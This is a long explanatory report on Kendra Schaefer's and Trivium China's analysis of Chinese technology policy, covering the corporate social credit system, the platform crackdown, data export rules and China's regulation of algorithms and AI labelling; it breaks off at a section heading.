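# Kendra Schaefer and Trivium China's research on Chinese technology policy

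## Who Kendra Schaefer is and how Trivium's technology research works

Kendra Schaefer is an American analyst of Chinese technology policy. She is a partner at Trivium China and leads its technology research. The consultancy tells companies and investors what the Chinese government is doing and may do next. Since 2020 her public work has covered the compliance records that Chinese agencies keep on companies, the rules for internet platforms, data and artificial intelligence, and the controls on chips, companies and AI models that cross the Chinese border. Most of what she and her colleagues write goes to paying subscribers, but the public can follow their work through interviews, a free podcast, a weekly email and the occasional long report.

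### Career

Schaefer came to policy from web design. She has been in China since 2002, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Kendra Schaefer*, a 2022 speaker profile, and began by building interfaces for foreign firms entering the Chinese market. She later advised such firms on how Chinese users behave. The profile credits her with more than 150 digital projects, as does the Hinrich Foundation's *Kendra Schaefer*. But Dreyer, in *Crackdown or Reform?*, a 2021 interview for the American Chamber of Commerce in China's magazine, counts more than 150 companies, so the figure is approximate.

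Her first jobs at Trivium were similar to this work. An older author page, The Next Web's *All Articles By Kendra Schaefer*, lists her as the firm's Creative Tech Director and a writer on Chinese user interfaces. By December 2020, when she spoke to a reporter for TechNode's *China's corporate social credit system* (2020), she was Trivium's head of tech policy research.

She still holds that post. Andrew Polk, one of Trivium's two founders, introduced her as Head of Tech Policy Research on the Trivium China podcast of 25 August 2026. She also runs the firm's IT department, so she chooses and pays for AI models as well as analysing policy on them. She was planning three trips to Washington and one to New York for September 2026, with "a lot of Amtrak", which suggests she now works from the United States.

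It is hard to establish how many people work under Schaefer because Trivium gives no head count in its account of its methods. A page of Trivium China (2021), updated since, lists an August 2023 talk by Schaefer and a colleague, associate director Tom Nunlist.

### What Trivium sells, and to whom

Polk founded the firm with Trey McArver. In March 2025, according to the Sinica Podcast's *Introducing the Trivium China Podcast*, it had offices in Washington, London, Shanghai and Beijing, and its clients were multinational companies and institutional investors. Clients can commission research on their own question, pay for regular monitoring of one sector, or subscribe to a daily service. On its home page, Trivium China offers a team of analysts for less than the cost of one full-time employee.

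Trivium China's *Trivium Subscriptions* lists four paid services. Neopol is for generalists, Finance covers banking and insurance rules, Markets is for investors, and Trivium Tech covers semiconductors, data policy, the regulation of large internet companies and online censorship. Individuals may buy Neopol and Finance, but Trivium sells Tech and Markets only to enterprises. Schaefer's team writes the daily technology note, which she calls Tech Daily. She was also chief editor of Tech Blips, an earlier paid newsletter on the same subjects.

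Trivium's free material is more limited. It sends a weekday email on a single development, called One Thing from Beijing, and a weekly email on climate policy. Since March 2025, the Sinica network, an independent publisher of podcasts and newsletters about China, has also carried Trivium's podcast and a weekly round-up. Both were still coming out on the Sinica Podcast site in late October 2026.

Trivium's clients also include government agencies and non-governmental organisations, according to a biography of Schaefer's colleague Cory Combs on the website of DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created to report on the security effects of economic ties with China, asked for Schaefer's study *China's Corporate Social Credit System* (2020), which describes Beijing's programme for rewarding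 and penalising companies based on their compliance records.

The companies usually want practical information. Schaefer said on the Trivium China podcast in July 2026 that multinationals had struggled for five years to get their own information out of China under its data rules. A year earlier, in Trivium China's *Dueling AI Development Strategies*, Polk advertised a specialised service for manufacturers who feared that Chinese export controls would cut off their supplies of critical minerals.

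### Chinese regulators and their documents

Three agencies recur in this work. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data security and AI services open to the public. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls and helps review technology transfers. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency and houses the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks.

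Other agencies also regulate technology. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology works alongside the CAC on data and network security, the State Administration for Market Regulation enforces competition law, the central bank oversees financial technology, and the securities regulator deals with companies that list shares abroad. A single internet company can therefore face four or five regulators with different aims. Schaefer's interpretation of a new document depends heavily on which agency issued it.

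The documents differ in legal force. China's legislature passes laws, which set out duties in broad terms. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues regulations under those laws. Ministries and agencies then write measures, which specify who must apply for what, to which office, and what happens to those who do not. Agencies often publish draft measures for comment before adopting them. A draft is not binding and may change, but it shows companies what the agency wants. On 21 August 2026, for example, the NDRC published a draft revision of its outbound investment measures that would require Chinese companies to report to regulators at every stage of an investment abroad.

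On the same day, the CAC published a 2026–2030 action plan for internet and AI companies. Such plans set a direction for officials but normally create no penalties by themselves, so reading this one as a set of new rules would overstate its effect.

An enforcement notice, by contrast, may be very short and take effect immediately. On 27 April 2026 the NDRC issued a one-sentence notice ordering the parties to Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, to undo the deal. In *Beijing Pulls a New Lever*, Polk (2026) sent free readers a note by Schaefer that traced the order to a set of 2020 measures on the security review of foreign investments. A company's lawyers could have learned almost nothing from the notice about who might be next, but they could at least learn from the measures which transactions fall under review and what regulators may order.

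Years can pass between a law and the rules needed to implement it. China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, and Schaefer told Dreyer that its mechanisms needed nearly five years to take shape. Two more data laws followed in 2021, and she expected five to ten years of upheaval while companies worked out what data they held and how they could legally send it abroad. Because of this delay, much of what Trivium's clients pay for is its judgement on which clauses an agency will enforce and when, which is harder to get than a translation of the law.

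### From document to client

According to Trivium China's *Our process*, the firm's research begins with analysts reading hundreds of Chinese-language laws, policies, articles and reports from state agencies, domestic media and think tanks every weekday. They also watch the State Council's press conferences and attend industry events. The firm relies chiefly on official documents and statements by regulators and leaders, but also uses local experts and the Chinese press.

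Language models now do some of this work. In the July podcast on Trivium China's use of AI, Schaefer gave an example, which she stressed was not exactly what the firm does. Given a million policy documents, a model can mark the ones that concern cars or semiconductors, or pull out the size of any subsidy, which would take a person countless hours. Trivium tried both American and Chinese models on such jobs. The American ones cost two to ten times as much, and about twenty times as much in one trial. In her example, a service that costs $100,000 a year to run with Chinese models would cost $1 million with American ones, and clients would not pay for that. The Chinese models were also better at handling Chinese policy documents. She considers the security risk low because the documents are public and the queries contain no client data.

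Analysts need to remember earlier documents to choose what to report. When Schaefer went through the CAC's August 2026 action plan on the Trivium China podcast, for example, she began by setting aside what regular readers already knew. Beijing still wanted technology companies to do more basic research, help digitise farming and manufacturing, obey competition law and stop forcing merchants to sell on only one platform. Repeating these demands confirmed that the state meant to keep pressing for them for another five years.

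She was most interested in the plan's measures to help companies compete abroad, which she had not seen the state set out in such detail before. Officials would use bodies such as the World Trade Organization to reduce obstacles for Chinese firms, warn them early of foreign trade restrictions, open centres to advise them on foreign law and build a database of overseas legal disputes. She also noticed that policymakers had grouped AI developers with e-commerce and software companies, which was new to her. The plan also included an unexplained line about regulating these companies' competitive behaviour overseas.

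To interpret that line, Schaefer drew on an earlier Trivium study of Chinese shopping platforms that were breaking product rules in the European Union. Trivium found that the platforms were partly behaving as they would in China, where a company answers a regulator's first visits with promises and expects several more visits before anything serious happens. European officials had assumed that the platforms did not care about the law. Schaefer thought that Beijing might now start calling such companies in when a foreign government complains. This is a plausible guess, and she acknowledged that the evidence was thin, saying she was "going on four words here".

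Knowing which agency is in charge of a policy can be as informative as reading its text. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that MOFCOM was leading talks with Chinese developers about restricting the export of AI models. Schaefer reasoned on the Trivium China podcast that the ministry has only a few instruments, mainly lists of goods and technologies that need an export licence, and that new restrictions might well take that form. This kind of inference is more reliable than guessing at leaders' intentions because anyone can look up an agency's legal powers. It fails if another agency takes over or if the press report was wrong.

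Close reading of official wording is riskier. When Washington loosened its controls on Nvidia's H20 chip in the summer of 2025, MOFCOM said the United States had acted unilaterally. On Trivium China's podcast, Schaefer took this as a sign that China may never have asked for the chips, which would count against the common theory that the two governments had traded chips for rare earths. She added that she had no knowledge of the negotiations and that Beijing may instead have disliked receiving a concession before it had set out its own terms. Her caution was warranted, because MOFCOM would have had reasons to deny bargaining for the chips even if it had done so.

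Clients receive the results as daily updates, long reports and personal briefings. Some of the material reaches the public later. Schaefer's note on Manus came out in the free weekly email two weeks after the NDRC's order. In it, she wrote that Trivium had warned in January that Beijing would intervene. *Rethinking Technology Export Controls*, which Polk sent out on 7 June 2026, analyzes Chinese state scientists' research on export controls. The analysis was on the firm's home page the following month.

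### What outsiders can check

Trivium China's *Exemptions or no exemptions?* (2025) shows why daily monitoring is useful and why it is hard to assess. On 25 April 2025 the Chinese business magazine *Caijing* confirmed that China had quietly exempted certain American chips from a planned 125% tariff. The article disappeared shortly afterwards, and no ministry had publicly confirmed the exemption. Trivium's analysts had seen the article and wrote a note the same day. A scholar researching the question a month later might have found nothing to cite. But readers without a subscription can see only the note's opening facts, so they cannot tell what Trivium concluded or judge whether it was right, and independent researchers cannot buy Trivium Tech as individuals.

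The same problem applies to every claim that the firm "flagged" something to clients in advance. Only subscribers can check whether the January warning about Manus was precise or vague, and outsiders cannot count the warnings that did not come true. Trivium chooses what to release in its free notes and podcasts, which also serve as advertising. Polk offers the firm's services near the start of each episode, and Schaefer's Manus note ended with an invitation to a free trial. Any consultancy would rather republish its successes than its failures. There is no evidence that Trivium hides its failures, but its success rate cannot be calculated from the public record.

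Many of Trivium's clients have money or operations in China, and the firm promises them "Facts, not agendas". Their interests differ, so the client list alone is not enough to infer a slant. A manufacturer in China wants access to the market, while a fund may profit from bad news, and both lose if a forecast is wrong. Schaefer's public statements don't consistently favor one side either. She thought the EU's fines on Chinese shopping platforms were probably justified, and she called MOFCOM "just terrible" at approving exports on time. But she also opposes an American ban on Chinese open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) unless there are cheap American alternatives. She has acknowledged a direct stake in this question, since her firm's own products depend on low model prices, so listeners can discount her argument or compare the prices themselves.

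Academic work is easier to check, because scholars normally lay out their sources and methods, and reviewers see the work before it appears. But few universities could pay a staff to read hundreds of official documents every weekday, and fewer still hear from companies each time a rule causes trouble. The daily reading also builds knowledge over time. Since 2020 Schaefer has followed Beijing's attempt to treat data as a factor of production, an economic input like land or labour, for which the state must build a market. She counts about twenty problems that officials are trying to solve, such as how to price data or register who may use it. She says outsiders miss the project because they look at one policy at a time, and each is dull by itself.

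One weakness of daily coverage is that it follows whatever people are arguing about that week. Schaefer raised this problem on the Trivium China podcast in July 2026. She recalled that for years people in her field talked only about the race between China and the United States to build 5G mobile networks, and said the narrow points they had used to define that race turned out not to matter much. She had recently asked a college class who had heard of the race, and no one raised a hand.

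## The 2020 report on China's corporate social credit system

The USCC asked Trivium for a study of the corporate social credit system, Beijing's compliance programme for companies. Foreign commentators often described the programme as a surveillance machine that gave every company a score. Schaefer was the lead author of the study, which is dated 16 November 2020. The Commission posted it on 8 December, with a disclaimer that publication does not necessarily imply its endorsement.

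Schaefer drew on several thousand Chinese primary sources, including laws, plans, data catalogues, technical manuals and procurement records. The last three are good evidence of what the system can do. For example, if the technical standards for a company's file have no channel for facial recognition video, such video cannot directly affect the file, regardless of what officials say about big data. Trivium also interviewed company executives and Chinese regulators.

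### How the system works

The idea dates from the late 1990s, when Premier Zhu Rongji asked a research team to find a remedy for fraud, counterfeiting and broken contracts, which the courts rarely punished. The team studied American credit reporting, in which someone who fails to pay a credit card bill may later pay more for a mortgage, and proposed treating compliance with the law in a similar way. The Chinese word for credit, *xinyong*, also means trustworthiness, so applying it to legal compliance was less odd in Chinese than in English. The State Council launched the national programme in 2014 under the NDRC and the central bank.

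Every company registered in China has an identification number, and at least 44 state agencies add records to the file under that number. Schaefer listed 19 categories of government record, including tax payments, licences, inspection results and fines. Agencies already kept 17 of these before the programme began. The two new categories were blacklist records, which identify companies with serious violations, and redlist records, which identify those with good compliance. About three quarters of the records on companies are open to the public, many of them on the Credit China website.

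In November 2019 there were forty national blacklists and eight redlists. A single agency controls each list and sets its criteria. The tax administration, for instance, can blacklist a company that owes more than 100,000 yuan. Other agencies sign a memorandum agreeing to impose their own penalties on anyone the first agency lists. A company on the agriculture ministry's blacklist faces 25 sanctions, including limits on government contracts, subsidies and share issuance. Redlists work the same way but grant benefits. A construction company on the transport ministry's redlist can claim 63 of them, such as faster permits and fewer inspections.

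A blacklisted company's legal representative, and others whom the agency holds responsible, may also be barred from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets or from managing companies in sensitive industries. This is meant to stop them from closing one firm and cheating again through another. Sometimes an individual's violations harm the company. One American firm told Trivium that organisers had restricted it from a large trade expo because of unrelated violations by senior staff. Schaefer knew of no rule that required this. Luisa Kinzius of Sinolytics, another consultancy on Chinese policy, told TechNode (2020) that links between personal and company records existed only in "very specific areas".

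### From violation to credit repair

Schaefer follows one company from its offence to the blacklist. Shanghai Husi, spelled "Hsui" in the study, was a subsidiary of the American food company OSI Group and supplied McDonald's and KFC. In 2014 a local television station reported that its staff were using expired meat and falsifying production dates. A court found the firm guilty in 2016, and the employees directly responsible went to prison. The Shanghai market regulator revoked the firm's production licences and put it on the food safety blacklist for two years. It also blacklisted the firm's quality supervisor, factory manager and planning director for five years.

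The company reportedly lost 6 billion yuan in the year after the scandal. Schaefer did not know how much of this loss was due to social credit penalties, but probably very little was, because the company was blacklisted two years after the broadcast. The case illustrates the blacklisting procedure better than its effect, since the loss of licences, customers and managers would have been enough to put the company out of business.

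Husi never repaired its credit and appears to have stopped operating. It might not have been able to, since the NDRC puts food safety violations in its most serious class, for which credit may be impossible to repair. A company with a lesser offence must first correct the problem and wait out a minimum period, usually at least three to six months and at most five years. It then applies to the agency that penalised it. If the agency accepts the application, it summons the company's legal representative to review the corrections and promise not to repeat the offence. Officials inspect the company or examine its evidence, decide within five days, and send the decision through the same channels that spread news of the penalty.

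This was the general pattern in 2020, but each agency had its own rules. Some companies complained of unresponsive officials and long waits. According to another account, some owners escaped a blacklist by paying for a short course and passing an exam. Two foreign multinationals told Trivium that they had learned of penalties only after the deadline for appeal. Schaefer also noted that a company might pay an unfair fine because contesting it would keep the company on the blacklist longer.

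### Scores, automation and missing data

Schaefer thought the word "system" was misleading. The government was centralising the data, but it had never described what the finished programme should look like, and the policies were a mixture of national plans, industry rules and city experiments. She told TechNode that the programme was "a bit like a jigsaw puzzle", with each part going into use when it was ready.

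Chinese regulators did score companies. The tax administration gave each company 100 points and deducted points for any of 95 violations. By September 2019 the NDRC had rated 33 million companies as excellent, good, fair or poor, although a company could not look up its own rating. Schaefer argued that such grades summarise a company's record and help regulators decide whom to inspect. In her account, a blacklisting causes a low grade, not the other way round. Kinzius, however, told TechNode that the lowest grade can bring the same consequences as being on a blacklist. Both may be right, since agencies use grades differently. The difference matters to companies because they can contest a recorded violation more easily than a grade they cannot see.

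Little of the system was automated. Inspectors and civil servants still created and entered the records by hand, and Schaefer found no way for facial recognition, social media or shopping data to enter a company's file directly. Some industrial zones used sensors to detect excess emissions. An abnormal reading could prompt an inspection, but an official still had to decide on any penalty.

The study's most original evidence is a comparison of ten agencies' own databases with the central files. Credit China showed 89% of the blacklist records issued by the customs and tax administrations, but only about 25% of those from the transport ministry, 20% from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and none from the housing ministry. These gaps weaken the whole mechanism, because if a transport blacklisting never reaches the central file, other agencies may not know to punish the offender.

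### Foreign companies and political pressure

Schaefer found no evidence that regulators were using the system unfairly against foreign firms, which was the USCC's main concern. Trivium checked the files of 51 American multinationals and found 44 of them on the tax redlist, including Google and FedEx, both of which had been in political disputes with China. TechNode mistakenly reported that these two were on a blacklist. Meanwhile, 1,391 Chinese state-owned enterprises were on the Supreme People's Court's blacklist for ignoring judgments. In conversations, executives at about 60 foreign businesses made no complaint of systematic disadvantage, and in a 2020 survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in China, only 8% of member companies viewed the system negatively.

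A company qualifies for the tax redlist by paying its taxes in full for two years and staying off every blacklist, which large multinationals with good accountants should manage. The redlist is therefore little evidence of whether food or environmental inspectors treat foreign companies fairly. The interviews add some evidence on this, but the interviewees were confidential and the system was new. Overall, the evidence is enough to reject the idea that discrimination was already common, but not to rule out individual cases.

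Schaefer was more worried about how officials might use the system later. Inspectors had wide discretion over whom to visit and what to pursue, and many blacklists had open-ended clauses. If relations with Washington worsened, officials could inspect American companies more harshly without changing any rules, and the system would spread the effect of each penalty. The aviation regulator had already shown another use in 2018, when it threatened to blacklist 44 foreign airlines if their websites continued to list Taiwan separately from China. Schaefer attributed that dispute mainly to China's demands about Taiwan, which predate social credit, but she accepted that the threat of a blacklist made such demands harder to resist.

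The Commission viewed the same findings more negatively. In its introduction to the study, it wrote that the system brings "considerable market access risk" for foreign firms, especially because Chinese companies and trade associations could help supply data and enforce blacklists. The worry is reasonable, since those bodies may include a foreign firm's competitors, but the Commission gave no example of this happening.

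### Advice to Congress

Schaefer ended with six recommendations. She proposed that the Department of Commerce open a channel where American companies could report unfair treatment under the system. She asked Congress to commission a study of China's wider effort to centralise government data, pass a federal privacy law that still allowed useful data sharing, and give American agencies a protected setting in which to experiment with pooling their records. She also recommended that the State Department help write international rules for regulatory technology, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission examine whether Chinese credit ratings could challenge American ones.

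Only the first deals directly with what might happen to an American company in China. Most of the others rest on a forecast that pooled data would make the Chinese state more capable and its methods attractive abroad. Schaefer acknowledged that this forecast was the least certain part of the study, and her figures on missing records gave reason to doubt it. The challenge to American credit ratings was even more speculative. An earlier venture with Chinese and Russian backing, the Universal Credit Ratings Group, had shown no significant activity since 2016 and never released its international ratings.

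The study is the only contribution by Schaefer to Congress or its commissions that web searches under her name found. The searches found no witness statement by her, but they may have missed a hearing at which she testified. The USCC's website has biographies of two of her colleagues, *Andrew Polk* (undated) and *Cory Combs* (2025), apparently because they were hearing witnesses. The USCC has since returned to Chinese data policy, and its *April 30 2026 Hearing Transcript* (2026) lists Andrew Lohn, Joseph Lin and Nigel Cory as the opening witnesses.

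### What other researchers found

Germany's Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) reached similar conclusions a few months later in *China's Social Credit System in 2021*. Its researchers built a database of 1,456 national and provincial documents and about 1,000 from cities, and examined 28 cities that Beijing had chosen as models. They found fragmented rules, no single score, and heavy reliance on human decisions, often supported by little more than Excel spreadsheets. Their figures on data sharing come from Schaefer's study, however, so these do not independently confirm her findings.

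MERICS found that the 28 cities had blacklisted just over 700,000 people and companies, equal to 0.5% of their combined population, and that between 70% and 90% of listings were for failing to obey court judgments. The institute also gave more attention to local abuse. Ningbo's environmental blacklist could include any violation that the city's environment department "believes" belongs there, and companies that had failed to pay small fines were on the same list as firms that had defaulted on billions. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who withdrew their children from schools with a compulsory Mandarin curriculum. Schaefer had written that officials could not blacklist companies on a completely arbitrary basis because the rules named the violations, but a rule like Ningbo's greatly weakens that safeguard.

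The most serious challenge to Schaefer's account came from the law professors Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt (2023), in *China's Corporate Social Credit System: The Dawn of Surveillance State Capitalism?* They relied on her study to describe the system, and accepted that it officially defines trustworthiness as compliance with obligations. They then tested whether companies' scores reflected anything else. Zhejiang was the only province that published the scores, so they collected them for all 531 companies based there and listed on China's domestic stock markets, as of 1 July 2021.

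Zhejiang scores companies out of 1,000. Compliance with laws and judgments accounts for 450 points, finance and taxation for 195, governance for 90 and basic data for 80. In these four categories, a company starts with full marks and loses points for bad conduct. The remaining 185 points are for "social responsibility", where a company starts at zero and earns points through government awards, redlistings, charitable donations and volunteering in activities approved by the Communist Party. The average score was 864, and about 90% of companies rated excellent or good. Companies averaged over 96% of the available points in each of the first four categories but only 38% in social responsibility, so they could raise their scores mainly by doing more of what the authorities reward.

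For 414 of the companies, Lin and Milhaupt had data on executives' careers. They counted a company as politically connected if its chief executive or any director had held a government or Party post of at least middling rank, and 54% qualified. In a regression that held other factors constant, connected companies had significantly higher scores. State ownership, Party-building clauses in company charters and profits made no significant difference to the total. Companies with more debt scored lower. When Lin and Milhaupt examined each category separately, they found that connected companies scored higher only in social responsibility and did not have better compliance records.

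Lin and Milhaupt concluded that the scores could push companies towards loyalty to Party policy, and that the system might lead to "surveillance state capitalism", in which the state uses data to supervise every firm. They acknowledged the limits of a sample from one province, but the study has others. The career data ended in March 2018, more than three years before the scores, and a correlation cannot show whether connections bring awards or successful, award-winning firms attract well-connected directors.

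The scoring rules also limit how much the political points matter. A company with full marks in the first four categories has 815 points, enough for a "good" rating without any awards or donations. It needs another 35 points from social responsibility to reach "excellent". Zhejiang increased its supervision of companies rated fair or poor, so a law-abiding firm could ignore the political points and still avoid the extra inspections. The danger is that officials can change the weights whenever they like.

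Schaefer's account still needs correcting, because the political element that Lin and Milhaupt found enters mainly through rewards, while she and most foreign companies were thinking about punishments. She wrote that officials understood trustworthiness "in legal rather than political terms", and the rules for blacklists largely support her. She had also identified awards as one of the few categories of record likely to grow and called Zhejiang's pilot the most advanced in the country, but she did not connect the two.

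### The policy after 2020

Schaefer expected Beijing to take back control from local officials, and it soon began to do so. According to MERICS, new State Council guidelines narrowed the definition of severe untrustworthiness and set procedures for blacklisting, and by December 2020 a draft social credit law was under internal review. In February 2021 the market regulator published draft rules to standardise its own blacklist. The State Council still allowed some local variation, so companies still had to follow different rules in different cities.

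She had also predicted that every province would have its own social credit regulations by 2023, and that the whole system would take about a decade to expand. By June 2022 most provinces had adopted general regulations, according to Lin and Milhaupt, but only 12 had published scoring standards. Just two, Zhejiang and Shandong, had finished digital systems for evaluating companies. Her timetable was much more accurate than the common belief that Beijing would switch the system on in 2020.

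Her prediction that algorithms would become more sophisticated had less support. A January 2021 revision of the Administrative Penalties Law called for people to review evidence that machines had collected, and MERICS took this as a sign that the authorities did not want automated punishment. The revision does not prove Schaefer wrong, because she had mainly expected that over ten or twenty years algorithms would help choose whom to inspect. The evidence for all these judgements ends in 2022, so it does not show what the system had become by 2026, or whether officials had begun to use it against American companies as relations with Washington changed.

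## Rules for platforms, data and AI services

Between 2020 and 2022, while officials were still building the social credit system, other Chinese regulators investigated and fined the country's largest internet companies and shut down whole lines of business. The speed of these actions alarmed investors. Schaefer commented on the campaign as it happened, and then on the data and AI rules that came with it.

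### The platform campaign and DiDi

Schaefer told Dreyer in 2021 that the campaign was several crackdowns, which different regulators were running at once for different reasons, though it looked like a single one from abroad. They targeted risky lending, illegal mergers, unfair algorithms, breaches of the data laws and the ownership structures that Chinese firms use to sell shares abroad. Public anger prompted other, more sudden moves, such as the ban on private tutoring companies. She said almost every part of the campaign had been developing for five to 15 years, but policymakers had only recently agreed on the kind of technology sector they wanted.

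DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, raised about $4 billion in New York at the end of June 2021. Two days later, on 2 July, the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of the company. This was the first such review it had opened publicly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Spotlight on the Emerging Chinese Data Protection Framework*. Chen (2021) writes in *Rapidly Implementing a Chinese Data Security Regime* that on 4 July the CAC reported serious violations in DiDi's handling of personal information and banned its app from online stores, and that on 5 July it announced similar investigations of other firms. DiDi also had to carry out rectification, the regulators' term for correcting named practices.

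The CAC eventually found that DiDi had collected far too much information. Bird & Bird's *Cybersecurity China* lists passengers' facial recognition data, ages, jobs and family relationships, and adds that DiDi analysed where people meant to travel without clearly telling them. The CAC also found that some of DiDi's data processing seriously affected national security. In July 2022 it fined the company about 8 billion yuan, a month after DiDi left the New York exchange.

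Schaefer had attributed the DiDi case mainly to the company's failure to obey local law. By her account, only about 60% of DiDi's rides were fully legal, with a licensed driver and a car allowed to work in that city, and DiDi was one of the better firms. It had ignored transport rules for years and then sought money from foreign investors. In her view, companies had to comply with Chinese law first, "and then you get a treat", meaning permission to raise capital abroad. She did not think Beijing wanted to force them to list at home.

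This helps explain why the listing angered regulators, but not the CAC's findings, which concerned personal data and national security rather than unlicensed drivers. DiDi's departure from New York also suggests that, for a company in its position, having to comply before listing abroad was little different in practice from having to list at home.

### Privacy and the market for data

In late April 2023 Schaefer appeared on the Sinica podcast with Jeremy Daum, a Yale legal scholar who runs the website China Law Translate. In the transcript, published by The China Project as *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*, she says that European law protects a person's data from everyone else, including the government, while in China the government and the citizen together protect it from hackers, marketers and companies. She called this a wild oversimplification,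 but used it to argue that the Chinese state has every reason to enforce privacy law against companies because it has largely exempted itself.

According to Daum, users of a Chinese website can usually appear under any name they like, but the site must keep a record linking that name to their real identity. The record is hidden from other users but available to the authorities.

China also restricts the data that companies may send abroad. Schaefer sees this as part of the plan to make data a factor of production, though people in Washington usually take it for protectionism. In 2021 she told Dreyer that officials sorted data by risk. State secrets and identity numbers are dangerous to trade and have little economic value, while carbon emissions data is safe and useful. Shopping habits fall in between, with some risk to individuals and considerable commercial value. Each agency had to classify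 the data in its own sector. On the Trivium China podcast in July 2026, she described the security rules as guardrails for a market, since companies that know what they may not trade can trade the rest with more confidence.

She pointed to three projects. The NDRC is piloting a register of rights to data sets, like a land registry. Local governments have set up exchanges where companies can list data for sale. State banks have started to accept data as collateral. In August 2024, a branch of Huaxia Bank in Chongqing lent 1.3 million yuan to a smart-city company after a local trading platform certified the value of its data.

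These projects are good evidence that officials want a data market, but weaker evidence that one exists. The loan was small, and Schaefer noted that most sellers on the exchanges are state-owned, which suggests that private companies are not very interested. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of a data economy that is "beginning to flourish". It dates the first significant step towards commercial use to 2022, after the main security laws. The State Council had already named data a factor of production in 2020, so Schaefer is probably right that officials planned to secure data first and trade it afterwards, rather than thinking of the market later.

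Schaefer thinks the security rules are so "over-calibrated" that they obstruct the trade they should make possible.

### Approvals for sending data abroad

The CAC's approval process for data exports is the obvious example. According to Trivium China's *Countdown to data export deadlines* (2023), the CAC issued measures in the summer of 2022 requiring companies to apply before exporting sensitive data. A backlog followed, and Polk said that Trivium had worked with clients for "months and months and months" to get their data out. In *Cross-border data laws* (2025), an interview for the Chinese business school CKGSB, Schaefer's colleague Tom Nunlist said that the early rules were "simply not manageable" and that enforcement had failed both businesses and regulators.

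In March 2024 the CAC relaxed its rules on sending data abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *China's New CBDT Regime*, a company exporting personal information must generally pass a CAC security assessment, file a standard contract with the CAC's provincial branch, or obtain a certificate from an accredited agency. Small volumes are now exempt, as are transfers for managing staff across borders, performing a contract or responding to an emergency. Companies still need an assessment to export "important data", which can include the mapping data that car makers use to train self-driving systems. Nunlist attributed the change largely to complaints from business, and said that many smaller firms hardly had to think about the rules any more.

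By March 2025 the CAC had completed 298 assessments, according to Mondaq's *China Clarifies Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules*. Of these, 44 involved important data, and seven of those failed. The 44 applications covered 509 data items, of which the CAC approved 325. So even important data can leave China, although the CAC held back more than a third of the items. The CAC's figures count only completed reviews, so they can't be used to calculate how long the queue was or how much the exemptions shortened it.

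The easing also inadvertently left some free-trade zones with stricter rules than the rest of the country. The CAC let the zones draw up their own lists of important data, expecting them to experiment. Beijing's zone, for example, took the national list for cars and added new categories.

### Three rules for algorithms

Over the same years, the CAC was writing rules for algorithms. Schaefer counts three main rules and argues that all of them regulate algorithms by function, which covers more than a rule about one product, such as fake videos or chatbots, would.

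The first has applied to recommendation algorithms since March 2022. Schaefer pointed out that it covers systems that constantly collect data from a platform's users and then direct them, including those that set deadlines for delivery drivers, as well as the shopping sites and social media feeds that most people associate with these algorithms. If one driver makes a trip in 15 minutes by running red lights, the algorithm may set the same deadline for the next driver.

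Sheehan (2023) describes its other provisions in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*. Users may switch off recommendations, delete the tags that companies use to profile them, and demand an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests. Companies may not use algorithms for excessive price discrimination. They must also "actively transmit positive energy" and adjust their lists of trending topics to suit the government.

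Developers must register with the CAC any algorithm that could influence public opinion, explain how they trained it and on what data, and assess its security. In August 2022 the CAC published short versions of the first thirty entries, which gave analysts their first look at the filings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022). These versions revealed little beyond general descriptions, such as that the shopping site Taobao recommends products based on users' "digital footprint and historical search data", a line quoted in *Chinese internet giants hand algorithm data to government*, a BBC story reposted by SLPI.

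Schaefer told McGregor (2022), in *China's Big Tech built some of the world's most powerful algorithms*, that she knew of no other country with a public list of "every piece of code" that manages people's online decisions. She exaggerated, since the list described only thirty algorithms and contained no code. She was more careful about what companies had given the CAC privately, calling its access to their code "a big question mark".

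The second rule took effect in January 2023 and covers deep synthesis, the legal term for text, images, sound or video that algorithms generate or alter. Officials were mainly worried about deepfakes, but their definition included chatbots. They had finished the rule on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The CAC published a draft of a third rule, on generative AI, on 11 April 2023. According to Schaefer, the agency wanted to deal with training data, which the deep synthesis rule had left out.

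Sheehan's history makes the breadth of these rules look less deliberate than Schaefer suggests. The first of them grew out of the Communist Party's alarm in 2017 at ByteDance's news apps, where algorithms chose what people read. Officials added protections for delivery workers after academics and journalists exposed their working conditions, and added the pricing provisions during the platform campaign. Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis" because it sounded less harmful than "deepfakes". Regulators ended up regulating functions partly because other people kept adding to their agenda.

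Schaefer also explained why the rules came so quickly. Chinese regulators "like to fail fast and often", she said, and in a one-party system they can issue an unfinished rule and revise it without a long political fight. Daum agreed that regulators moved quickly, but thought they were always dealing with the same problems, such as unrest and misinformation, in new technical forms. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who helped develop the official theory behind this style of rulemaking, discusses it in the Sinica Podcast's *Agile Governance*, recorded in June 2026. Much of the burden falls on companies, which have to build products before they know exactly what officials will require.

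### Labels and traceability

Labelling is an example of an unfinished rule. Daum distinguished two requirements. The first is a visible label telling the public that a machine made what they are looking at. The second is a technical label, which may be hidden in the code behind an image or text and lets investigators identify the tool that produced it.

Schaefer connected the technical label with an older principle of Chinese internet regulation, that everything online should be traceable to someone responsible. People must show identification to get a phone number, and websites register users by that number. Even a connected car needs a chip registered to its owner. She thought machine-written text would be much harder to trace, since copying a chatbot's answer out of the app leaves the label behind. Users are not allowed to remove labels, but Daum wondered whether someone could be liable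 for passing on text that had already lost its label.

Schaefer expected officials to settle such questions company by company and perhaps write down the answers later. To some extent they did. Separate labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require both visible and hidden labels and make platforms check for the hidden ones. This helps with images and video, but copied text still loses its label.

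### The generative AI draft as a test

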